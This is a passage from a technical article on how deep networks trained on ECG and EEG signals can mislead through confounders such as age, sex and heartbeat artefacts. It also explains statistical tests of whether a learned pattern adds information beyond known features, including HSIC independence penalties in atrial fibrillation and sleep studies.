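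In Hughes and colleagues' study, a network detected menstrual disorders from the ECG with an AUC of 0.84, though there is little reason to think that these disorders have their own effect on the heart's electrical activity. The patients with this diagnosis were 41 years old on average, compared with 62 for everyone else. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.82, and a simple model with age, sex, ethnicity and body mass index gave 0.92. The network had therefore most likely estimated age and sex, and it could do the same for any other diagnosis that depends on them. The result also held up at a second hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, where the team trained a separate network on ECGs from another manufacturer's machines, so a test on other equipment would not have revealed the confounding.

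A negative control reveals only biases it shares with the outcome of interest. Menstrual disorders are a good check for the influence of age and sex, but they wouldn't show whether doctors' decisions about scans had distorted the labels for valve disease.

Another useful check is how well a score for one disease predicts others. In the same study, the network's score for respiratory failure detected sepsis with an AUC of 0.84, the same as its score for sepsis. Of the 37 non-cardiac conditions that the network detected best, its scores for just four could detect 35. A pattern extracted from the sepsis score might therefore be a sign of severe illness in general.

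### Inferring a person's sex from the EEG

Networks can tell a person's sex from an EEG, which experts can't reliably do by eye. In *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*, van Putten, Olbrich and Arns (2018) trained a network on 1,000 healthy adults, and it correctly classified 81% of 308 others. The recordings came from six laboratories with the same amplifiers, no one was in both the training and test sets, and recorded sex is a fairly reliable label. Leakage, differences in equipment and labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain this accuracy.

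The team then generated artificial signals that strongly activated the network's filters. These signals had the most power in the beta band. Beta power alone identified the sex of 70% of people. The team concluded that "brain rhythms are sex specific" and connected the result with reports that women are better at recognising emotions.

Electrodes on the scalp pick up signals from the heart, muscles and eyes as well as the brain. Brain signals also change as they pass through the skull and other tissue, which differ between men and women. The team corrected for eye movements but doesn't describe removing heart signals.

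Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues (2023), in *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers*, tried to separate these sources. They used hospital EEGs that neurologists had judged normal, 1,140 for training and 142 for testing. Their network had about 6,400 adjustable weights, compared with nine million in the 2018 network, but an enlarged version combining 30 networks also reached 81%. An attribution map showed that the standard version relied mostly on the moments of the QRS complex, which means it was mainly using the heartbeat rather than brain activity.

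They next removed the heart and eye signals, altered the cleaned EEGs in two ways, and trained new networks on each version. One version shuffled the time points within each segment, which destroys all waveforms and frequencies but preserves the distribution of voltage across the scalp at each moment. The other shifted each electrode's signal by a random amount of up to 200 milliseconds, which preserves the waveforms and frequencies but destroys that distribution. The accuracies below are averages of the figures for men and women, so guessing gives 50%.

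| Signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw EEG | 78% |
| Heart and eye signals removed | 74% |
| Cleaned, time points shuffled | 68% |
| Cleaned, electrodes shifted in time | 61% (not significant) |
| One ECG channel only | 58% (not significant) |

No frequency band stood out, either. Jochmann and colleagues argue that if the difference came from brain activity, some frequencies should matter more than others. They think anatomy is at least part of the cause, because the shape and composition of the head affect how a signal spreads over the scalp, whatever its frequency.

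This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Men's and women's brains might be active in slightly different places, which would also change the distribution across the scalp. The gap between 68% and 61% is about ten of the 142 people. The EEGs came from patients in all sorts of conditions, more than half of them on drugs that affect the EEG, and a network this small may have missed subtle differences in frequency. Its failure with the single ECG channel is also weak evidence about the heart, since the larger network that Hicks and colleagues trained on ECGs identified sex with 89% accuracy.

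*Predicting Sex From EEG* (Bučková, Brunovský and colleagues, 2020) also provides evidence for the beta-band hypothesis, the only one it tested. Among 134 patients with depression, women had more relative beta power (beta power as a share of total power) at all 19 electrodes. Relative beta power alone identified sex with an AUC of 0.72 before treatment and 0.74 after it. Simple damping by the skull doesn't easily explain this result, because weakening all frequencies equally would not change the beta share. But muscle activity also extends into the beta band, and the study doesn't show whether the extra power came from the brain.

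Later networks are more accurate, but they don't settle the question. *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation* reports 90.7% accuracy on 356 people. It also says that Bučková and colleagues achieved 83.45% on people left out of training. In Bučková and colleagues' own table, 83.45% is the accuracy of models tested on their training data, and the accuracy on left-out people is 66.55%.

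The evidence suggests that much of the networks' ability to tell men and women apart comes from anatomy and signals from outside the brain. The heart's contribution is well documented for one network. The beta difference has replicated, but its origin is unknown. The claim that the networks detect sex-specific brain rhythms goes beyond this evidence. Researchers could test it by measuring people's heads with MRI and comparing men and women with similar head size and skull thickness. If a network could no longer tell them apart, anatomy would be the likely explanation.

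Jochmann and colleagues warn that sex is a likely hidden confounder in EEG studies of disease. Depression and Alzheimer's disease are more common in women, and Parkinson's disease is more common in men. If a network with 6,400 weights can detect sex, the much larger networks trained to detect these diseases surely can too.

### Large test sets and small p-values

van Putten and colleagues reported a p-value below 0.00001. To get it, they assigned a sex at random to each of the 308 test subjects, 100,000 times over, and the best accuracy that chance produced was 63%. An accuracy of 81% is therefore not luck. But the calculation compares the result only with a world in which the recordings have no connection with sex at all. A heartbeat in the EEG and the shape of the skull are both connected with sex, so a network that used nothing else could pass the same test.

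A larger test set doesn't help with this either. If n people contribute to an estimate, its average squared error is

bias² + variance / n

Including more people reduces the second term but leaves the bias unchanged. In the T-wave example, collecting a hundred times as many records would give 8,000 cases against 2,000. The ratio would still be four, but its confidence interval would be much narrower.

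The confounded result for menstrual disorders came from a test set of 476,434 ECGs. With that many, 1,110 of the 1,243 diagnoses passed a significance threshold of about 0.000008. In the leaking Alzheimer's experiment, 98 people supplied up to 14,700 test segments, and the 99.8% accuracy would have an extremely small p-value if anyone treated those segments as independent. Zare's classifier identified the dataset perfectly and fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, so its result was not due to chance, but it still had nothing to do with dementia.

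## What it means for a pattern to carry independent information

A pattern that passes the checks for artefacts, leaks and misleading labels may still be a known measurement in a new form. To count as a discovery, it has to provide information about the outcome "over and above" the known features, as Beer and colleagues put it.

Call the outcome y, the list of known features f and the candidate pattern g. The pattern carries independent information about y beyond f if y and g remain dependent once f is fixed. In symbols,

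P(y | f, g) ≠ P(y | f)

for at least some values of f and g that occur in real people. Fixing f means comparing people who are alike in every known feature. Suppose f is age and sex, g is the number of sleep spindles and y is later dementia. If 70-year-old women with few spindles develop dementia as often as 70-year-old women with many, and the same holds for men and at every other age, the spindle count carries no independent information. It could still predict dementia in the population as a whole, through age.

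It is easy to confuse this property with two others: that g is unrelated to f, and that g predicts y by itself.

### A noise channel, two coins and an old interval

Suppose the outcome y is a signal s. One electrode records the signal with noise, x₁ = s + n, and another records only the noise, x₂ = n. The signal and the noise are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Half of the variance of x₁ comes from the signal, so x₁ alone explains half of the variation in y (R² = 0.5), while x₂ alone explains none of it. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so the two together explain all of it (R² = 1). If x₁ is 2, the best guess for y from x₁ alone is 1. If x₂ is also known to be 1.5, then y must be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

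This makes x₂ a suppressor, since it helps only by correcting x₁. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives epilepsy as an example. A model that detects seizures in one brain region might also rely on a noise probe in a region that the disease doesn't affect.

The exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, y, is 1 if the coins land differently and 0 if they land the same way. Knowing how one coin landed leaves y equally likely to be 0 or 1, but knowing both determines y.

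In the opposite case, the pattern is redundant. The corrected QT interval helps identify people with long QT syndrome, but it adds no information if f already contains the QT and RR intervals, because it can be calculated from them. The table compares these cases with two simpler ones.

| Known feature f and pattern g | Is g related to f? | Does g predict y alone? | Does g add to f? |
|---|---|---|---|
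| Noisy signal, and the noise alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| First coin, and second coin | No | No | Yes |
| QT and RR, and corrected QT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any feature, and an irrelevant coin toss | No | No | No |
| Two separate causes of y | No | Yes | Yes |

If g is completely unrelated to f and still predicts y, it must add information to f, because its link with y cannot run through the known features. Beer and colleagues' independence penalty, which discourages a network from learning anything related to the known features, relies on this. But a pattern can also add information when it is related to f, so someone who accepted only unrelated patterns would miss any real sign of disease that happens to vary with, say, heart rate.

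### When the extra information is only about the noise

By the definition above, the noise channel carries independent information about y, though it would be a poor discovery. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model predicts the disease better if it compares each person's blood pressure with that of others the same age. Age then improves the prediction even though the disease is equally common at all ages.

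Haufe and colleagues want attribution methods to mark a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome by itself. They report that gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and counterfactuals all fail this requirement. Deleting a feature to see whether accuracy drops doesn't help either, since deleting the suppressor x₂ makes the predictions worse. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), attribution methods also cannot distinguish a suppressor from a confounder.

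The requirement excludes suppressors, but it would also exclude both coins, which together fully explain y. That seems too strict for discovery. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors as something people hope to find with these methods. But few real interactions are so perfectly balanced that neither part shows any association alone.

Gjølbye and colleagues constructed a case in which both criteria fail. The outcome is whether two signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign, and the recordings are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where d is noise. None of the three recordings is associated with the outcome on its own, and each adds information to the other two, yet x₃ is pure noise. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the model by a linear one near a single data point, then measures how strongly each input varies with that approximation's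 output. It gave x₃ a score of almost zero, while three common attribution methods gave it substantial importance. With real recordings, it may be simpler to find out where the signal comes from. If a "new EEG marker" comes from an electrode that mostly picks up eye movements, the model is probably using it to remove eye-movement noise from the other electrodes' signals.

### Nested regression

The usual test for independent information compares two regression models. For a yes-or-no outcome, they are

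log odds of y = a + b·f

log odds of y = a + b·f + c·g

The models are nested, meaning that the smaller one is the larger one with c set to zero. Each model has a log-likelihood ℓ, which is the sum, over all the people, of the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

LR = 2 · (ℓ of the larger model − ℓ of the smaller model)

If g adds nothing, LR follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each added coefficient. If adding one pattern raises ℓ from −240 to −235, LR is 10. An improvement this large would occur by chance in about two of every thousand samples.

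This calculation assumes that the people are independent, so ten ECGs from one patient can't count as ten patients. It also assumes that the regression uses f correctly. If QT and RR enter the model linearly, corrected QT could easily pass the test as new information even though it is completely redundant. The test can also miss new information. In the two-coin example, the second coin raises the chance that y is 1 when the first shows tails and lowers it when the first shows heads. These effects cancel, so c is near zero and the test detects nothing unless the regression includes the product f·g.

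### The change in AUC

Researchers can also fit one model with f and another with both f and g, then compare their AUCs on the same held-out people. This works with any kind of model, including a random forest, which could detect the interaction between the coins without an explicit interaction term. It also measures the size of the improvement, which a p-value doesn't.

The comparison assumes that both models make good use of their inputs. If a team tunes the model that includes g much more thoroughly than the baseline, part of the difference in performance will come from the tuning. An unchanged AUC is fairly weak evidence that g adds nothing, because AUC barely responds to a rare pattern, even a decisive one.

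### Shuffling among people who are alike

When f has only a few possible values, researchers can avoid modelling it by using the local permutation test described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). They divide people into groups with the same f, shuffle the values of g within each group, and recalculate how strongly g is linked to y. Shuffling keeps the relation between g and f but breaks any further relation between g and y. If they do this 999 times and four shuffles give a link at least as strong as the one in the original data, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 999), or 0.005.

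Shuffling g across the whole sample would be a mistake because it would also break the relation between g and f, making a copy of a known feature look like new information.

The test assumes that people in the same group have the same f, which is hard to arrange with continuous features. If researchers group people by decade of age, the 69-year-olds in a group will have fewer spindles and more dementia than the 60-year-olds, and the spindle count will seem to add information when it only reflects age. Narrower groups reduce this problem but soon have too few people in them. Five features with four levels each already make 1,024 groups, and shuffling does nothing in a group with only one person.

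*The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by making some shuffles more likely than others. A low spindle count, for example, would usually go to another older person. Researchers must first estimate how g is distributed for any given f, and errors in that estimate can produce false positives.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that if f is continuous, a test that controls false positives in every situation has no power to detect anything. The paper recommends choosing a test whose assumptions are easy to judge. In the test it proposes, researchers predict g from f and y from f, with any suitable regression method, and check whether the two prediction errors are correlated.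 The test is valid if both regressions are reasonably accurate. It would still miss the second coin, because the correlation is positive when the first coin shows one side and negative when it shows the other, so the two cancel out.

### Which known features, and how well anyone measured them

The results of all these tests depend on the list f. The spindle count might add a lot of information when f contains only sex and heart rate, but none once f also includes age, so a claim that a pattern is "independent" means little without the list.

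Measurement error makes this worse. Take the earlier example in which T-wave height explains 20% of the variation in an outcome, but the software measures it with an error that reduces this to 16%. Now suppose that a network has learned to measure the same height, with an equally large error that is independent of the software's. Researchers add the network's version to the regression as g. Combining two measurements halves the variance of the error, so the model now explains

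20% × 1/(1 + 0.125) = 17.8%

The improvement of 1.8 percentage points is real, and the new model would be better in the clinic, but g is only a second measurement of T-wave height. The improvement would not be statistically significant in a typical sample of 100 patients (p would be about 0.14), but with 1,000 patients, p would be below 0.00001.

So more data makes this kind of false discovery more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found the same in simulations of psychological research. When samples were large and measurements moderately reliable, false positive rates in some cases approached 100%. They recommend structural equation models, which estimate the true quantity behind its noisy measurements. Two ECG recordings taken a few minutes apart would show how noisy the software's measurements are.

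A negative result can also mislead. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that researchers use the same statistical test whether f is a confounder, a rival predictor or a mediator (a step on the way from g to y). In one of its examples, if eating more raised blood pressure only through the extra salt, energy intake would add no information about blood pressure once sodium intake is fixed, but eating less would still lower blood pressure. Similarly, a pattern that reflects an early stage of a disease may fail the test because it adds nothing to a well-known sign of a later stage, even though it might be the more interesting of the two.

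### Carriers of a phospholamban mutation

Phospholamban (PLN) is a protein that helps regulate calcium in heart muscle cells. A mutation in its gene, p.Arg14del, can lead to heart muscle disease and dangerous arrhythmias. In *Discovering and Visualizing Disease-Specific Electrocardiogram Features Using Deep Learning*, van de Leur, Bos and colleagues looked for ECG features that distinguish carriers of this mutation, then tested whether those features added anything to the established features.

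They trained a network on median beats from 69 carriers and 1,380 matched controls, then tested it on another 17 carriers and 340 controls. Its AUC was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.91 to 0.99). It correctly identified 14 of the 17 carriers (sensitivity 0.82) and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 340 controls (specificity 0.93).

A variant of guided Grad-CAM highlighted two signs already known in these patients, low QRS voltages and inverted T waves. It also made the known signs more specific by highlighting smaller R and T waves in leads V2 and V3, and led the team to a new sign, a longer PR duration. Adding the features the team had identified to a logistic regression that already included the established ones significantly improved the model (p < 0.001).

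This is stronger evidence than a map alone. Arends and colleagues, from the same group in Utrecht, later found that attribution methods for ECG networks have limited reliability, but the regression can still show that a feature carries independent information even if the map that highlighted it was wrong.

It is less clear what the team discovered. Smaller R and T waves in V2 and V3 are a finer measurement of a sign that was already on the list, so some of the improvement may have the same source as in the T-wave example. The PR interval is one of the oldest measurements in cardiology, and only its link with this mutation is new. That link's contribution could be measured by adding PR duration alone to a model that already has the finer voltage measurements. The p-value also doesn't measure how much the model improved. With one added feature, any LR above 10.8 gives p < 0.001, and even a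 very small effect can reach that in a large enough sample.

In the group's later work on the same mutation, van de Leur, de Brouwer and colleagues' *ECG-only explainable deep learning algorithm predicts the risk for malignant ventricular arrhythmia*, the network predicted dangerous arrhythmias in carriers with an AUC of 0.79, about as well as an existing model that needs several tests. That could save patients some examinations. But two models can perform equally well whether they use the same information or completely different information, and only a model with both sets of inputs would show which is the case here.

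### Choosing and testing a pattern on the same people

Suppose a researcher measures 100 patterns in 100 people, and none of the patterns is related to the outcome. The strongest will typically have a correlation of about 0.27 and a p-value of about 0.007. If the researcher reports only that pattern, it looks like a solid finding, but in new people its correlation with the outcome will be zero on average. The same problem affects real patterns, but less severely. A lead and cut-off chosen because they work best in one sample will usually work less well in the next.

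The standard corrections for testing many patterns require knowing how many someone tried. Nobody can count the shapes that a neural network could have learned in training, so those corrections don't work here.

The remedy is to split the sample by patient first. Researchers use one part to train the network, study its maps and altered signals, and write down an exact definition of the pattern. They then measure the pattern in the other part and run the test once, using a list of known features also fixed in advance. Chance quirks of the first part don't recur in the second, so they don't bias the p-value or the estimated improvement. If the test fails and the researchers adjust the definition, the second part no longer provides an independent test, and they need data from new people.

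Using the network's own output as g requires more care, because the network has already fitted the outcomes of the people it trained on. Its output predicts their outcomes better than it would predict new people's, so a regression fitted on the same people would give it too much weight. Beer and colleagues therefore trained their representation on one set of recordings, fitted a small network from the representation to the label on a second set, and measured accuracy on a third.

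All this requires a lot of data, which is hard to get for a rare mutation. The PLN study had 86 carriers. A regression on the 69 whose ECGs had trained the network would give a p-value that is too small, while a regression on the other 17 could easily miss a useful feature. Researchers could swap the two parts and repeat the procedure, but they might find a different pattern each time. Testing the pattern on carriers from another hospital would be better.

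## Removing known features from a network: atrial fibrillation and sleep

The usual tests for independent information apply to a pattern that someone has already extracted. Beer and colleagues instead built the comparison with known features into the network's training. They supplied those features and penalised the network for learning anything related to them, so that whatever it learned would be unrelated to them.

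The first author's blog post *Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery* describes the procedure the team had in mind. Researchers train a network without restrictions, study its maps and extract a first set of features. They then remove those features, train again, see what the network uses next, and repeat until nothing predictive is left. Testing this procedure required tasks with known answers, so the team chose atrial fibrillation on the ECG and REM sleep on the EEG. They did not aim to discover anything new about either.

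### Joining the known features to the network

Call the known features of a recording f and the network's learned representation g. An ordinary network predicts the label y from g alone. In Beer and colleagues' design, the final layer receives both lists side by side:

log odds of y = a + b·f + c·g

This has the same form as the larger of two nested regression models, except that training adjusts g itself as well as the weights. Because f feeds directly into the output, the network gains little from recomputing the irregularity of the heartbeat. According to the blog post, the team could not get both reasonable accuracy and sufficient independence without this step.

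The final layer is linear, so it can only add up weighted features. If the risk depended on the product of two known features, b·f could not express that dependence. The network could compute the product as part of g, but the penalty discourages this because the product is related to f.

### The independence penalty

The penalty has to measure how strongly f and g depend on each other. Covariance only detects straight-line relationships, so it can miss other kinds of dependence. For example, if four recordings have f = −1, 0, 0, 1 and g = f², then g = 1, 0, 0, 1 and the covariance is zero, although f determines g completely.

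Greenfeld and Shalit (2019), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, describe a way around this. Two variables are independent if the covariance is zero between every bounded continuous function of one and every such function of the other, not just between the variables themselves. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) tests this by comparing pairs of recordings, which avoids having to check infinitely many functions one by one.

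The calculation starts with a kernel, a formula for how similar two recordings are. Beer and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel:

k(f_i, f_j) = exp(−‖f_i − f_j‖² / σ²)

Two recordings with identical features have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the features move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. (Both the paper and the blog post print the formula without the minus sign, which must be a slip. With σ = 1, the first and last recordings in the example would then have a similarity of about 55, and identical ones a similarity of 1.)

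For n recordings, these similarities fill an n-by-n matrix K for the known features and another, L, for the learned ones. The criterion is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

H is the matrix with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying a matrix by H on both sides centres it, which means subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean and adding back the overall mean. The trace equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred matrices. It is large when pairs of recordings that are similar in f also tend to be similar in g.

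For the four recordings above, with σ = 1, the similarities are:

| Pair of recordings | Similarity in f | Similarity in g |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Five of the six pairs match perfectly, and the HSIC is 0.109, so the criterion detects a relationship that covariance misses. But four recordings are far too few to conclude anything. If we shuffle the values of g at random, the HSIC is 0.109 a third of the time and 0.069 otherwise, so it stays above zero even when the pairing is random. Greenfeld and Shalit report that this bias is of order 1/n, where n is the number of recordings. The bias matters because networks usually train on small batches, and the criterion can only compare recordings within a batch.

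Beer and colleagues set the bandwidth σ to the median distance between recordings. They could compute this once for f, but kept updating it for g because g changes during training. With a fixed σ, the network could avoid the penalty by shrinking all its learned numbers towards zero, which would make every pair of recordings look alike, and enlarging the weights c to compensate.

The complete loss is

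loss = Σ_i cross-entropy(ŷ_i, y_i) + λ · HSIC(f, g)

The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The network can learn the known features if λ is zero, and may learn nothing useful if λ is very large. The team tuned λ so that the whole model stayed accurate and g became sufficiently independent of f.

### Checking what is left in g

A penalty only discourages dependence, so Beer and colleagues tested how much remained by training another network to predict f from g and averaging its R² over all the known features. A value near zero suggests that g no longer contains them, but an average can hide an exception. If g still predicted one of the eight RR features with an R² of 0.4 and the other seven not at all, the average would be only 0.05.

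They also checked whether g still contained information about the label y by training a small three-layer network to predict y from g and measuring its accuracy on held-out recordings. Accuracy above chance would mean that g contained information worth investigating.

### Atrial fibrillation

The single-lead ECGs came from a public competition, the 2017 PhysioNet Challenge. The team used 771 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 7,711 others. They trained the network four times: without known features, with the eight RR features, with the seven P-wave features, and with both sets.

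Without known features, g alone gave the right label 94% of the time. Removing one of the two sets lowered this to 57% or 58%, depending on the set, and removing both lowered it to 52%. Guessing would give 50%, because the team had balanced the two groups.

When the team removed one of the two classic signs of atrial fibrillation, the class activation maps, averaged around the R peak, shifted towards the other, roughly as a cardiologist would hope. With the RR features removed, the map had a clear hump from about 300 to 100 milliseconds before the R peak. The P wave lies in this range, which nearly matches the window from which the team had computed the P-wave features. With the P-wave features removed, the activation moved towards the R peak, as one might expect from a network that times the beats.

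This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but the test was easy. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and a hump at the P wave is much easier to recognise when you have just removed the only other candidate. A harder test would be to show the maps to cardiologists who don't know which features the team removed.

The maps also describe only the c·g part of the score. In the constrained networks, g predicted the label only slightly better than chance, but rescaling each map to the range 0 to 1 makes a weak signal look as prominent as a strong one.

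### How far the accuracy had to fall

Beer and colleagues conclude that networks trained on this task are "likely rediscovering known features". The drop from 94% to 52% is weaker support for that than it looks, because requiring independence from the known features would have caused most of the drop even if the network had found something new.

Information theory gives a first idea of how much. A balanced yes-or-no label contains 1 bit of information. The known features alone reached an accuracy of 95.5%, and being wrong 4.5% of the time leaves at most

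−0.045·log₂(0.045) − 0.955·log₂(0.955) ≈ 0.26 bits

unexplained. Write I(g; y) for the information that g contains about y, and H(y | f) for what remains unknown about y once f is known. If g is independent of f, then

I(g; y) ≤ I(g; y | f) ≤ H(y | f) ≤ 0.26 bits

The first step holds because, when f and g are independent, knowing f can't reduce the information g provides about y. The second holds because, once f is known, g can't provide more information about y than the uncertainty that remains. With 0.26 bits of information, a classifier can predict a balanced label with at most about 79% accuracy. So a g independent of f could not have come close to 94%, whatever the network had learned.

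The true limit is much lower. Because the labels are balanced, features that make both kinds of error equally often will flag half of the patients. Any prediction based on g is independent of those flags, so it agrees with them exactly half of the time. It can exceed 50% accuracy only by being right about the 4.5% of patients whom the features get wrong, so its accuracy is at most 50% + 4.5% = 54.5%.

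This is a special case of a theorem in Zhao and Gordon's *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). They proved that if predictions are independent of which of two groups a person belongs to, such as men or women, the error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. Here the groups are the patients whom the features flag and those whom they don't. Their rates of atrial fibrillation are 95.5% and 4.5%, so the two error rates add up to at least 91%, an average of at least 45.5%.

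*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) gives a matching formula for information, which lowers the limit from 0.26 bits to 0.09. The paper also covers outcomes on a continuous scale, where the limit is less strict. If the known features explain 70% of the variation in such an outcome, a g that is independent of them can explain up to 30%.

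When the label is yes-or-no, a pattern that is independent of the known features can be very useful alongside them yet look nearly useless alone. In an imaginary group of 2,000 patients, half have atrial fibrillation, and the known features misclassify 45 people in each half. A new pattern appears only in the 45 patients whose atrial fibrillation the features miss and in 45 of the 955 whose atrial fibrillation they catch. It is independent of the features' classification, since it occurs in 45 of the 1,000 people they classify as having atrial fibrillation and in 45 of the 1,000 they classify as not having it. A doctor who diagnosed atrial fibrillation whenever either the features or the pattern indicated it would catch every case in the group. Used alone, the pattern would identify only 90 of the 1,000 cases, and its accuracy would be (90 + 1,000) / 2,000, or 54.5%, which is close to the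 50% expected from a coin toss.

The next table compares these ceilings with what Beer and colleagues found. The accuracies for the single feature sets are approximate.

| Known features removed | Accuracy of those features alone | Ceiling for an independent g | Accuracy from g alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 94% |
| RR features | 94% | 56% | 57–58% |
| P-wave features | 87% | 63% | 57–58% |
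| Both | 95.5% | 54.5% | 52% |

With the RR features removed, g did slightly better than its ceiling, which is possible if some dependence remained or if the features' errors were uneven. For example, if all the errors were missed cases, the ceiling in the bottom row would rise from 54.5% to about 58%.

The same row shows the problem. P-wave features predict atrial fibrillation with about 87% accuracy, but g reached only 57% or 58%, even though the penalty on the RR features was the only constraint on what the network could learn. P waves disappear in the same patients whose heartbeat is irregular, so a representation that must be independent of irregularity loses most of the information in P waves. If cardiologists had not known about the P wave, they could have concluded from g's accuracy that there was almost nothing left to find.

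The 52% with both sets removed is 2 points above guessing, out of a possible 4.5. With a test set of 1,500 recordings, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, so the network could have learned nothing new, or it could have learned a pattern that explains most of the features' mistakes.

### Whether the network found anything new

The conclusion may well be right anyway, because a simpler comparison supports it. The unconstrained network reached 94% and the known features 95.5%, so there was no performance gap to explain. The network and the features could still be wrong about different patients. To check this without a built-in ceiling, researchers could combine f with a g trained without any penalty and test whether the combination beats f alone on held-out people.

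Beer and colleagues did build a model from both sources, with both feature sets and the penalty, but it reached only 92.1%. (The paper's text and table disagree about this model, and this figure is from the table.) The drop from 95.5% with the known features alone is strange, because a model that also receives g can give it a weight of zero. The linear final layer may explain the drop, if the classifier for the features alone could combine them nonlinearly. Or the weights may have fitted quirks of the training recordings. In either case, a network that makes poor use of the known features it is given is not a very good way to measure what else the ECG contains.

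The training and test data may also have shared recordings. The original groups differ in size by a factor of ten, and the team balanced them by duplicating recordings with atrial fibrillation. It is unclear from the text whether they did this before or after splitting the data. If they did it before, nearly every test recording with atrial fibrillation would have had an identical copy in the training data, and any flexible model could have scored well by memorising. This would inflate the high accuracies, including the 94% and perhaps the 95.5%, and make the comparison that best supports the conclusion less reliable. It can't explain why g did so badly under the penalty.

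### New signs that the penalty erases

Most undiscovered signs of a disease are probably related to the known ones, because the disease causes both. Suppose that a new sign appears in 80% of people with atrial fibrillation and 10% of people without it, and that within each of those groups it is independent of the known features. In the imaginary sample of 2,000, the sign would appear in 77% of the people whom the features flag and 13% of those whom they clear. The penalty would push the network away from the sign because of this strong dependence, even though the sign would be useful. Among the people whom the features clear, the chance of atrial fibrillation is 4.5%, but it would be 27% for those with the sign and 1% for those without it.

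A different penalty would spare such a sign. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, penalise only the dependence between f and g that remains once y is fixed. For a yes-or-no label, the simplest way to do this is to compute the HSIC separately among people with and without the disease. (Their own method is for continuous labels, which can't be divided up like this, and they tested it on benchmark problems and images, not physiological signals.)

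This condition suits the search for discoveries rather well. If f and g are independent within each group, the log odds simply add up:

log odds of y given f and g = log odds of y + log [P(f | y = 1) / P(f | y = 0)] + log [P(g | y = 1) / P(g | y = 0)]

If g predicts y by itself, the last term varies, so g carries independent information unless f already determines y. The conditional penalty would still erase a sign that varies with a known feature within the groups. Many signs vary this way with heart rate.

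Imposing both penalties at full strength would leave features with no predictive signal. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that this happens whenever an outcome is more common in one group than in another and the features are independent of the group both overall and within each outcome. They also show that partial removal can keep some of the signal, and work out the best possible trade-off. This is a reason to report results from Beer and colleagues' method for a range of λ instead of one tuned value. A curve showing how the accuracy from g falls as the dependence on f falls would be much more informative than its end point, which the theory already largely determines.

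### Old features that it lets through

Independence from f also doesn't guarantee that g is new, because f contains only what the software measured. Go back to the T wave whose true height explains 20% of the variation in an outcome, while the software's noisy measurement explains 16%. A network that saw the true height T could compute

g = T − 0.8·f

When heights and errors are normally distributed, this difference is independent of f, and it explains the missing 4 percentage points. It would pass both of Beer and colleagues' checks, but it is only the software's measurement error, and a cardiologist who studied the map would end up looking at the T wave again.

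The sleep experiment raises a similar problem, since four numbers can't describe everything that experts know about the frequencies in an EEG.

### Eye movements in the sleep EEG

This experiment imitates a situation in which a researcher already hypothesizes that eye movements help to distinguish REM sleep from non-REM sleep on the EEG. Beer and colleagues removed the relative power in the four frequency bands, and g alone was still 90.3% accurate. About 80% of the epochs were non-REM, so a model that always predicted non-REM would be right about 80% of the time.

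The averaged map, aligned to the eye movements, peaked when they occurred. The network never received the separate recording of the eyes, so it was apparently responding to something in the EEG that happens when the eyes move.

The high accuracy is consistent with the ceilings in the ECG experiment, because the ceiling depends on how good the known features are. The ceiling can also help check whether g is independent of those features. Suppose the band powers alone flag about a fifth of the epochs as REM. If g is 90.3% accurate and independent of the band powers, they can identify at most 59% of REM epochs. So either the four band powers are fairly poor at identifying REM, or the penalty left g partly dependent on them.

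Some of what remained in g was probably frequency information in another form. *A Low Computational Cost Algorithm for REM Sleep Detection* reports detecting 88.7% of REM epochs in 15 people from a single number, the difference between two edge frequencies in the 8 to 16 hertz range. That difference depends on how power is distributed within the range, which the four band powers don't show, so a network could learn it and remain largely independent of them.

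The same paper cites evidence that eye movements occupy at most 27% of REM sleep. They come in bursts, and some epochs may contain none. The peak in the map therefore doesn't show how much of the 90.3% comes from eye movements. We could find out by measuring the accuracy separately for REM epochs with and without eye movements.

#### A real pattern that may not come from the brain

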